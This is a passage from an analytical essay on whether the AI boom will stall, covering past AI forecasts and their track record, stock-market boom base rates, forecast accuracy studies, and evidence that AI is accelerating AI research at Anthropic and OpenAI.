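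Marcus's argument was about scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. Researchers at OpenAI had found that scaling improved performance predictably. Marcus replied that they had measured how well models predicted words, which isn't the same as understanding. He added that such regularities can end, as Moore's law arguably had. He also cited studies in which larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As a remedy, he proposed combining deep learning with older methods that use explicit symbols and rules. In a recent contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entries.

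The text was more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that AI was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" and gave no deadline. His claim about common sense soon looked wrong. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, up from 85.5% for its predecessor. His concern about truthfulness held up better, since GPT-4 and later models still invented facts.

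Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns", arguing that progress in some directions is not progress in all of them. He later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. That claim is narrower than the essay's title, "deep learning is hitting a wall", and harder to refute, because companies did not rely on scaling alone. They also trained models in new ways and connected them to search engines and programs that run code. Marcus can fairly call some of these systems hybrids, but they still rely mainly on deep learning, and a reader who took his title literally in 2022 would have expected much less of it.

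### The plateau reports and GPT-5

The next round of warnings came from inside the companies. In November 2024 The Information reported, in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg soon described similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

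The reports were largely right about Orion. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by July had withdrawn it from its service for developers in favour of cheaper models that did about as well. But progress was already coming from another method, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers and so teaches it to work through problems step by step. In December 2024, about six weeks after the first report, OpenAI announced that o3, a model trained this way, had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, had scored 5%. Sutskever had spoken only of pre-training and expected researchers to find something else to scale, so readers who took the reports to mean that AI had stopped improving went further than he did.

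OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport took the disappointment as support for the more modest view that AI tools would improve steadily but gradually. Senator notes that the release also made people more sceptical that scaling would lead to AGI.

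This described expectations accurately. Whether improvement had slowed depends on the comparison. GPT-5 was only modestly better than o3, but OpenAI had released o3 just four months earlier, and frequent releases made each step look small. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about an hour and a half for o3 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The increase implies a doubling in roughly six months, slightly faster than the seven months METR had found over the previous six years.

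Later results are harder to reconcile with a stall. By 2025 researchers had replaced the original ARC puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on the new set in May 2025. GPT-5 scored about 10%, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

A third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, so the jump was not confined to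 one company.

Astra's two scores differ by 30 points, which shows that a result depends partly on how testers connect the model to the test. Companies also work hard to score well on famous benchmarks, and puzzles don't measure truthfulness or usefulness at work. Even so, anyone who thought in August 2025 that this kind of reasoning had nearly stopped improving was proved wrong within 15 months.

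### The claims side by side

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress will continue** | | | | |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; 1996 at the earliest |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Missed; no agreed date since |
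| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Missed |
| 1962 | Good | Machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" | A generation, so about 1997 | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, in *Life* (he denied it) | A machine has average human intelligence | 1978 | Missed |
| 1982 | Fifth Generation project | A machine thinks, talks and obeys spoken commands | 1992 | Missed; phones with voice assistants sold from 2011 |
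| 2012 | Brin | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars | 2017 | Arguable; 2020 without an employee at the wheel |
| 2016 | Hinton | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed for the job as a whole |
| 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels carry passengers in large numbers | 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up in 2022 |
| 2016 | Zimmer | Most Lyft rides are self-driving | 2021 | Missed |
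| 2019 | Musk | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| **Progress is stalling** | | | | |
| 1973 | Lighthill | No general system that learns from a large body of knowledge | 2000 | Correct |
| 1973 | Lighthill | Reading handwriting is out of reach | None | Machines did it commercially in the 1990s |
| 1984 | McDermott | High expectations could lead to an "AI winter" | None | Began about three years later |
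| 2022 | Marcus | Scaling may be near diminishing returns | None | Models kept improving, with new methods as well as scale |
| 2024 | Sutskever and press reports | Gains from larger pre-training are shrinking | None | Held for Orion; another method took over |
| 2025 | Critics of GPT-5 | Progress has become gradual | None | ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from about 10% to 95.8% in 15 months |

The optimists usually got the timing wrong. All 13 of their claims had a deadline, and 12 missed it, though several came true later. The delays varied too much for a simple correction. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as they had allowed, while Brin's prediction took at most 1.6 times as long.

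The sceptics seldom gave a date, so most of their claims could not be proved wrong. They often identified a real limit, such as the combinatorial explosion or the shrinking returns from pre-training. They or their readers went wrong when they treated the limit of one method as the limit of the whole field. How long a limit holds the field back depends on how soon somebody finds another method. That took decades after Lighthill's report, but a new method was already in use when the plateau reports appeared.

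### Which claims people remember

Twelve misses out of 13 can't be treated as a base rate, because these claims are famous, many of them for failing so badly. Hardly anyone quotes the 42% of computer scientists who said in 1972 that human-level AI was more than 50 years away. Muehlhauser adds that sceptics in the early years may have had less reason than optimists to publish a forecast. He also found that about 70% of a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

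Choosing which warnings to count can favour the optimists too. Suleyman's remark that sceptics "keep predicting walls" and "keep being wrong" fits the warnings since 2022 fairly well, but it leaves out the earlier ones from Lighthill and McDermott. A list of warnings drawn up in 1993, soon after Symbolics went bankrupt, would have made the sceptics look right.

A fairer method is to score every forecast in a set collected before the outcomes were known. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* did this with researchers' estimates of when AI would reach various milestones. After five years, AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics.

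## How much a confident claim adds to the base rate

About half of the American industries whose shares had doubled in two years went on to crash. The proportion of "no crash" claims that turned out wrong can be very different, because people make such claims more often in some booms than in others, and more often at some stages of a boom.

Suppose five out of ten booms crash. If those five attract eight confident denials each and the other five attract two each, 40 of the 50 denials (80%) are wrong, although only half of the booms crashed. If the booms that crash attract two denials each and the others attract eight, only 20% are wrong.

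Whether a confident claim proves right can depend on when in a boom it is made. According to Greenwood and colleagues, American computer hardware shares doubled in the year after March 1999, so a prediction that month that they would be higher in a year was correct. The same prediction at the peak in August 2000 was followed by a 68% fall over the next seven months.

Nobody has counted how often confident claims that a boom will not stall prove right across a representative set of booms. Templeton's 20% was an impression, and many of the best-known AI forecasts are famous because they failed. People are less likely to remember correct predictions that a boom would not stall. For example, American software shares had doubled by August 1978 and rose another 128% over the next two years, but hardly anyone now quotes the people who said then that software would not crash.

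A researcher could do a proper count using the month in which Greenwood and colleagues first identified each of their 40 run-ups. The researcher would search that month's newspapers for confident denials, without looking at what happened next, and only then compare the booms that crashed with those that did not.

### What one claim is worth

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with new evidence. Applying it here requires knowing how often people make the claim in booms that continue and how often they make it in booms that crash.

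Suppose that half of all booms crash, and that people confidently deny a coming crash in 90% of the booms that continue and 80% of those that crash. Out of 100 booms, 45 have a denial and continue, while 40 have a denial and crash. Somebody who hears a denial is in one of those 85 booms, so the chance of no crash is 45/85, or 53%. It was 50% before anyone spoke. In general:

odds of no crash after the claim = odds before it × (share of continuing booms with the claim ÷ share of crashing booms with the claim)

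The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 90/80 or 1.125. The speaker's tone matters only if people sound more certain in booms that will continue than in booms that will crash.

The absence of a denial would be more informative here. Only 15 of the 100 booms have no denial, and ten of those crash, so the chance of no crash falls to 33% for a boom without one.

Ten people making the same claim can also seem more persuasive than they should. If each had reached the view independently, the ratio would be 1.125 to the tenth power, or 3.2, and the chance of no crash would rise to 76%. If all ten had read the same analyst's report, the chance would stay close to 53%.

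Investors who treat "this time is different" as a warning sign are assuming that people make the claim more often in booms that crash than in booms that continue, which means a ratio below one. If people made it in 80% of continuing booms and 95% of crashing ones, hearing it would lower the chance of no crash from 50% to 46%. These investors may be right, but showing it would require a count of how often people made the claim in each kind of boom, and that count is missing.

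### The track record that would help

The table starts from a 50% chance of a crash and shows how much four speakers' denials would add.

| Denies a crash in booms that continue | Denies a crash in booms that crash | Chance of no crash after a denial | Chance of no crash without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Never silent |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

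The speaker in the first row is right about half of all booms and can truthfully advertise those successes, but the denials add nothing to the base rate because this speaker makes them about every boom. A useful record has to include booms the speaker expected to end. The speaker in the last row rarely commits to a view, but their denials are as informative as those of the speaker in the third row.

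The economist Bryan Caplan has a record somewhat like that last row. He makes precise public bets, and when the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known forecasters, Caplan had won all 23 that had been settled. He mostly waits for someone else to make a rash claim and then bets against it, so his willingness to bet is informative. He has also been lucky. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and Britain left 30 days after that date.

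Few people can build such a record on booms alone. The 40 run-ups fall into about 15 separate episodes over 84 years, so a commentator sees five or six in a 30-year career. Somebody who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of being right five times in a row. Among 1,000 commentators guessing, about 31 would be right all five times, and journalists would probably turn to them first in the next boom.

### How technology forecasts have scored

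Researchers have scored a related kind of claim, that a particular technology will exist or be in use by some date. The scores show how often confident statements about technology come true, though the forecasters were not predicting whether a boom would stall.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "okay", the second-best grade. About 45% passed, including widespread business use of computers but not human hibernation or mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications passed, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributed this difference to computing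 costs, which were already falling steadily in 1967 and gave forecasters a trend to extend.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a harder test, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast, for example, succeeded if the event came after seven to 13 years. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. Of the nine features tested, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

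Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, but nearly all of the best-known AI predictions came true late or not at all. Their lateness may therefore reflect which AI predictions people remember more than a general tendency in technology forecasts.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, described the project in a 2012 report for the US Defense Department. Forecasts based on quantitative trends got the timing right more often than those based on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). This is a reason to give a measured trend more weight than a confident claim.

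Mullins then studied long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2018. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the results hard to learn from. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. There was also no convincing baseline for comparison. A 45% hit rate is impressive if most informed people would have given the predicted events a 10% chance, but poor if they would have given them 60%.

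*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the best result, an average score of 0.76 out of 1 for 81 forecasts for about 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists each scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge. Full marks required only that someone in any technologically advanced country had a tested, commercial or experimental system by 2020. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did better (0.87) than those about weapons, armour and vehicles (0.65).

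Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from the scoring rules. A weapon that was forecast in 1996 to arrive in 2020 but was ready in 2001 counts as a success for Kott and Perconti. It fails under Fye and colleagues' rule because it came 19 years early and the rule allows about seven. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. Their list includes contradictory forecasts. One source expected laser weapons on combat aircraft, and another expected none on aircraft or ground vehicles.

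### Science fiction writers and futurists

Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, summed up their record as not great but not terrible. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study and chose the three because they were famous for their stories, so nobody could say he had picked them for being right.

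Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and had a clear outcome, Asimov got 23 of 52 right, Clarke 129 of 277 and Heinlein 19 of 60. These totals leave out 69 ambiguous cases. Counting his as wrong would lower Asimov's rate from 44% to 35%. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the author's average.

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, considered this a decent result for casual guesses by novelists. He argued that today's more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously even if they are only as good.

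Luu was much harsher about futurists. Supporters of the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of a list of his predictions had come true. Luu checked the same list and put the figure at 7%. Two other futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, scored 3% and 10%. Luu required predictions to be true as written and thought Karnofsky had been too generous to Kurzweil.

Their disagreement was partly about how to add up ratings. Volunteers had rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky relied on a summary in which 12% of all the ratings were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found three that rounded to "true". A reply to Luu, *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, used the most common rating for each prediction and found 14. The share counted as "true" therefore ranges from 3% to 13%, depending on the method.

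| Scored by | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 by Kahn and Wiener for 2000 | Average rating of "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology for about 2020 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
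| Leech | 389 by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Judged correct, ambiguous cases left out | 44% |
| Luu | Lists by Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon | True as written | 3–10% |

Luu's strict rule is better for judging a claim that a boom will not stall before a given date, because people may invest or plan based on that date. Karnofsky was asking whether thinking about the distant future is worthwhile at all, and for that purpose a prediction that comes true a year late is still good.

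### Does expertise help?

Luu thought that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply, while most of the futurists understood theirs only superficially. One of the accurate forecasters, the programmer Steve Yegge, scored about 50% on his software predictions under the same strict rule. But Luu chose these forecasters from memory, knowing that they had done well, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison.

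In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by many Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. This is evidence against automatically favouring either the insider who says a boom will continue or the sceptic who says it won't.

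### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Most of these studies cannot show whether confident forecasters were more accurate, because few of the forecasters gave probabilities. Scorers also removed some of the forecasters' stated doubt. When forecasters wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a prediction that it would be available. A commenter on the reply pointed out that Luu did not grade predictions that something "may" happen.

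Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) took this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. If they had given every item a 92% chance and 45% had come true, their average Brier score would have been 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks their predictions could still be useful. That is reasonable as long as readers ignore the stated confidence.

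Overconfidence is common outside technology too. A review that Muehlhauser cites found that when untrained people said they were 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions, they were right 70 to 80% of the time. If a speaker is overconfident to that degree, a listener could treat 90% as 75%. But this correction is based on quiz questions with immediate answers, and nobody has tested it on claims about booms.

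Recent contests on AI did ask for probabilities, and forecasters erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt began a contest to forecast scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems by mid-2022, and it solved 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasters had considered the results very unlikely. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most and did so again the next year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus made the best-calibrated forecasts, meaning that their probabilities best matched the outcomes.

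A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that then happened, and experts 24.6%, according to institute figures reported by Longterm Wiki. Those averages imply Brier scores of at least 0.82 and 0.57, so both groups did worse on these questions than someone who always said 50%.

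The comparison is a little unfair because it covers only advances that happened, so a forecaster who gave every advance a 99% chance would have scored very well. Both contests also took place during the same burst of AI progress, which makes them close to a single case. They are good evidence that an excellent record on other subjects did not carry over to AI in those years, but weaker evidence that optimists about AI will keep beating their critics, because the same optimism would do badly if progress slowed.

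### Error margins on a small count

The base rate itself is uncertain because it comes from so few booms. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that fit an observed count reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 21 crashes in 40 run-ups, p is 0.525 and the interval is about 37% to 67%.

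That assumes 40 independent cases, but many of the run-ups happened around the same time. Combining those leaves about 15 episodes, give or take one depending on how they are grouped. Every industry on the list crashed in six of the 15, including 1928–29 and 1999–2000, and none crashed in seven, including 1954 and 1992. In the other two, the late 1960s and 1979–80, some industries crashed and others didn't. With 15 cases instead of 40 and the same share of crashes, the interval widens to about 29% to 75%.

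Merging run-ups like this relies on hindsight, so Greenwood and colleagues kept all 40 and adjusted their statistical tests to allow for links between run-ups in the same year. Their main finding holds either way, since even 29% is twice the 14% risk of a crash in an ordinary two-year period.

Estimates from smaller groups have wider margins of error. The 80% crash rate after a rise of 150% comes from 12 crashes in 15 run-ups, and its interval is 55% to 93% even if all 15 were independent. None of these margins includes the effect of the choice of definitions, which can matter more. Estimates of how often booms crash ranged from 4% to 80% depending on the definitions used.

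### The range for each kind of stall

Expectations and technical performance have usable base rates, but investment does not. The figure of about 75% for booms that needed physical construction is based on share prices, and spending can keep rising after shares fall, as it did on British railways after share prices peaked in 1845. The 29% to 75% range from share prices could be used for investment, but only as a placeholder.

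Adoption has no base rate either. Railways and the internet kept spreading after their crashes, but people remember them because they succeeded. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of forecasts about American factories and found errors in both directions. Systems for linking factory equipment fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while the internet spread much faster than expected in the 1990s.

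| What stalls | Range that the evidence supports | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations, measured by share prices | About 50% within two years of an industry's shares doubling, with a margin of 29% to 75%; about 20% after a rise of half | Fair: a clear rule, but few independent episodes |
| Expectations, measured by Gartner's charts | At least 50% slump at some point, and about 60% of those do not recover | Weak: Gartner's placements are judgements, and technologies leave the charts for many reasons |
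| Investment | No count; 29% to 75% as a placeholder | Poor: case histories and share prices |
| Technical performance | About 20% within ten years; under 2% for the fastest, steadiest trends and about 25% for noisier ones | Fair: a tested formula, but the data leave out many failures |
| Adoption | No count and no defensible range | Poor: a few well-known cases |

No count of confident claims exists for any row. If the likelihood ratio of 1.125 from the invented example were about right, a confident denial would lower the chance of a share-price crash from 50% to 47%, and the chance of a stall in technical performance from 20% to 18%. Both changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in the base rates.

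## Testing the reasons given for why AI is different

Confidence alone should barely change an estimate based on how often past booms stalled, but a good reason can change it a lot. Chip designers had a good reason in 1974, when they could explain through Dennard scaling how smaller transistors could run faster without overheating, and clock speeds kept rising for 30 years. People commonly give four reasons why AI will not stall: AI speeds up its own research, progress comes from better algorithms as well as more spending, customers are already paying, and the companies building AI are rich.

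Three questions help in judging a reason given for why AI is different. Did people give the same reason in earlier booms that stalled? If so, it does not set AI apart. Would the difference it describes remove the cause that ended those booms? Has anyone measured that difference, ideally someone who gains nothing from the result? The answers can depend on the kind of stall, since a reason to expect technical performance to keep improving may not be a reason to expect share prices to hold up.

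### AI speeds up AI research

Unlike products in most industries, AI models help to invent their successors. They now write code, run experiments and find bugs at the companies that build them, so a better model may speed up work on the next one. If an obstacle slowed progress, the models could help researchers find a way round it.

The best evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models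 About Twice as Fast* (2026), that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. On those figures, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

OpenAI has a narrower measure of how often its agents finish the work researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports a success rate of 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

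Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 5% to 43%, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46% although the agents are no better. METR's findings make it unlikely that this explains all of the improvement, but how much agents really improved is uncertain. Success also varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the running of finished models.

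Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in "effective compute" comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

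Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stayed the same, making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but self-reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

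Cotra's argument weakens the case that this feedback protects against a stall. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of help from AI speeds up progress only temporarily, so the help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks it may grow very quickly, and points out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But by the same argument, progress could slip back towards its old rate if AI stops becoming more useful for research.

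Kwa, another METR researcher, stresses the work that AI has not sped up. If researchers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, even instant coding can at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. In a September report, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI similarly expected the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks and described compute as "another gating factor".

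*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is more relevant to a stall than the 1.9 figure because it is about the future, but outsiders cannot check it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

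The estimate of 1.9 is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's explanations that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Models are also getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

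METR disclosed two modest conflicts of interest: Anthropic gave it free use of its models, though no payment, and one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. Anthropic's own figures deserve more caution because they rely partly on Claude's own ratings, as The Rundown AI pointed out. The company reports that the share of this work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

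For technical performance, the reason does fairly well on the three tests. People had made similar claims before. Good expected machines to set off an explosion in science by 1978, but no machine was doing the research then. Chips are a better precedent, because engineers have long designed new chips with software that runs on older ones. That feedback helped engineers do more within physical limits but didn't remove them, and clock speeds still hit a limit in 2004.

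General AI methods stalled in the 1970s because researchers ran out of ways around the combinatorial explosion. Faster research should shorten the search for a new method, so it addresses the cause of that stall. METR has measured the speed-up, but only at one company and on tasks with clear answers. Faster research would not stop investors from deciding that they had paid too much for AI shares.

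### Algorithms as well as spending

If progress came only from spending more on computing, it would slow as soon as the spending did. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and co-founder, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

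That complicates Suleyman's account, in which leading models take more than 10²⁶ operations and the growth in that number matters most. It need not contradict him, because "most" allows exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) argued that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶. But if a company can advance the frontier with less computing than outsiders thought, it can probably keep improving its models for a while on a flat budget.

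The usual reply is that many algorithmic gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* sets out this argument, which comes from a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one in a small training run, but needs a tenth of the computation in a very large one. A company that moves from small runs to large ones over several years will record steady algorithmic progress from this one discovery, but the gain will stop growing if the runs do.

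The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017–18. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds a second large gain from 2022, when researchers corrected a mistake about how to divide computation between a model's size and its training data. It draws on the same paper as Forethought's notes, so the two are not independent support for each other.

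This reply is stronger for the decade up to about 2023 than for 2026. If frontier models improved this year without much larger training runs, scale alone can't have produced the gains. But researchers may still need a lot of computing power to discover such improvements, because they have to test their ideas. Kaplan accepts this and describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company's total spending on computing can grow rapidly even when each finished model takes a modest share of it.

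Efficiency gains have a poor record of protecting investment in earlier booms. Around 2000, better equipment let telecoms companies send far more traffic down each fibre, which worsened the glut of capacity. More efficient algorithms could likewise leave data centres underused if each task needed less computing and customers did not ask for enough extra tasks to make up for it. So these algorithms offer some protection against a stall in technical performance but may leave investors worse off.

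This argument is weakest on measurement. Kaplan works for Anthropic, which filed in 2026 to go public, and investors would like to hear that it gets more out of each dollar of computing. He published a chart of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's curve the month before. Both curves fall over time, but they leave out the gains from reinforcement learning, and they do not by themselves show how much of the fall came from better algorithms rather than more computing.

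### Customers who already pay

Railway and fibre companies built far ahead of demand. Warren and Gildea think AI companies have not done so yet, although their count of earlier construction booms is the most pessimistic available. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

Demand also appears to exceed supply. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

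The 143% applies to data centres that already exist. Warren and Gildea calculate that covering the ones committed for the next two years would take revenue growth of 64% a year. If growth at that rate for two years would exactly cover the cost, the yearly cost must rise to about 3.8 times its present level. Slower growth would leave a gap:

| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years (now = 100) | Share of yearly cost covered |
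|---|---|---|
| 64% | 269 | 100% |
| 50% | 225 | 84% |
| 30% | 169 | 63% |
| 0% | 100 | 37% |

In practice, companies would cancel some of the projects before the gap grew that large. Warren and Gildea note that companies can still cut orders for chips that suppliers have not delivered. Cancelling would protect the companies from losses, but it would also be a stall in investment.

The 143% figure depends on how long chips stay in use. A chip that costs $30,000 costs $5,000 a year if its owner uses it for six years and $10,000 a year if a better one replaces it after three. If chips made up 60% of the yearly cost, halving their time in use would raise the total by 60%, and revenue would cover 89% of it. Warren and Gildea do not state their assumptions in their summary, and they write for a publisher that sells AI analysis to investors.

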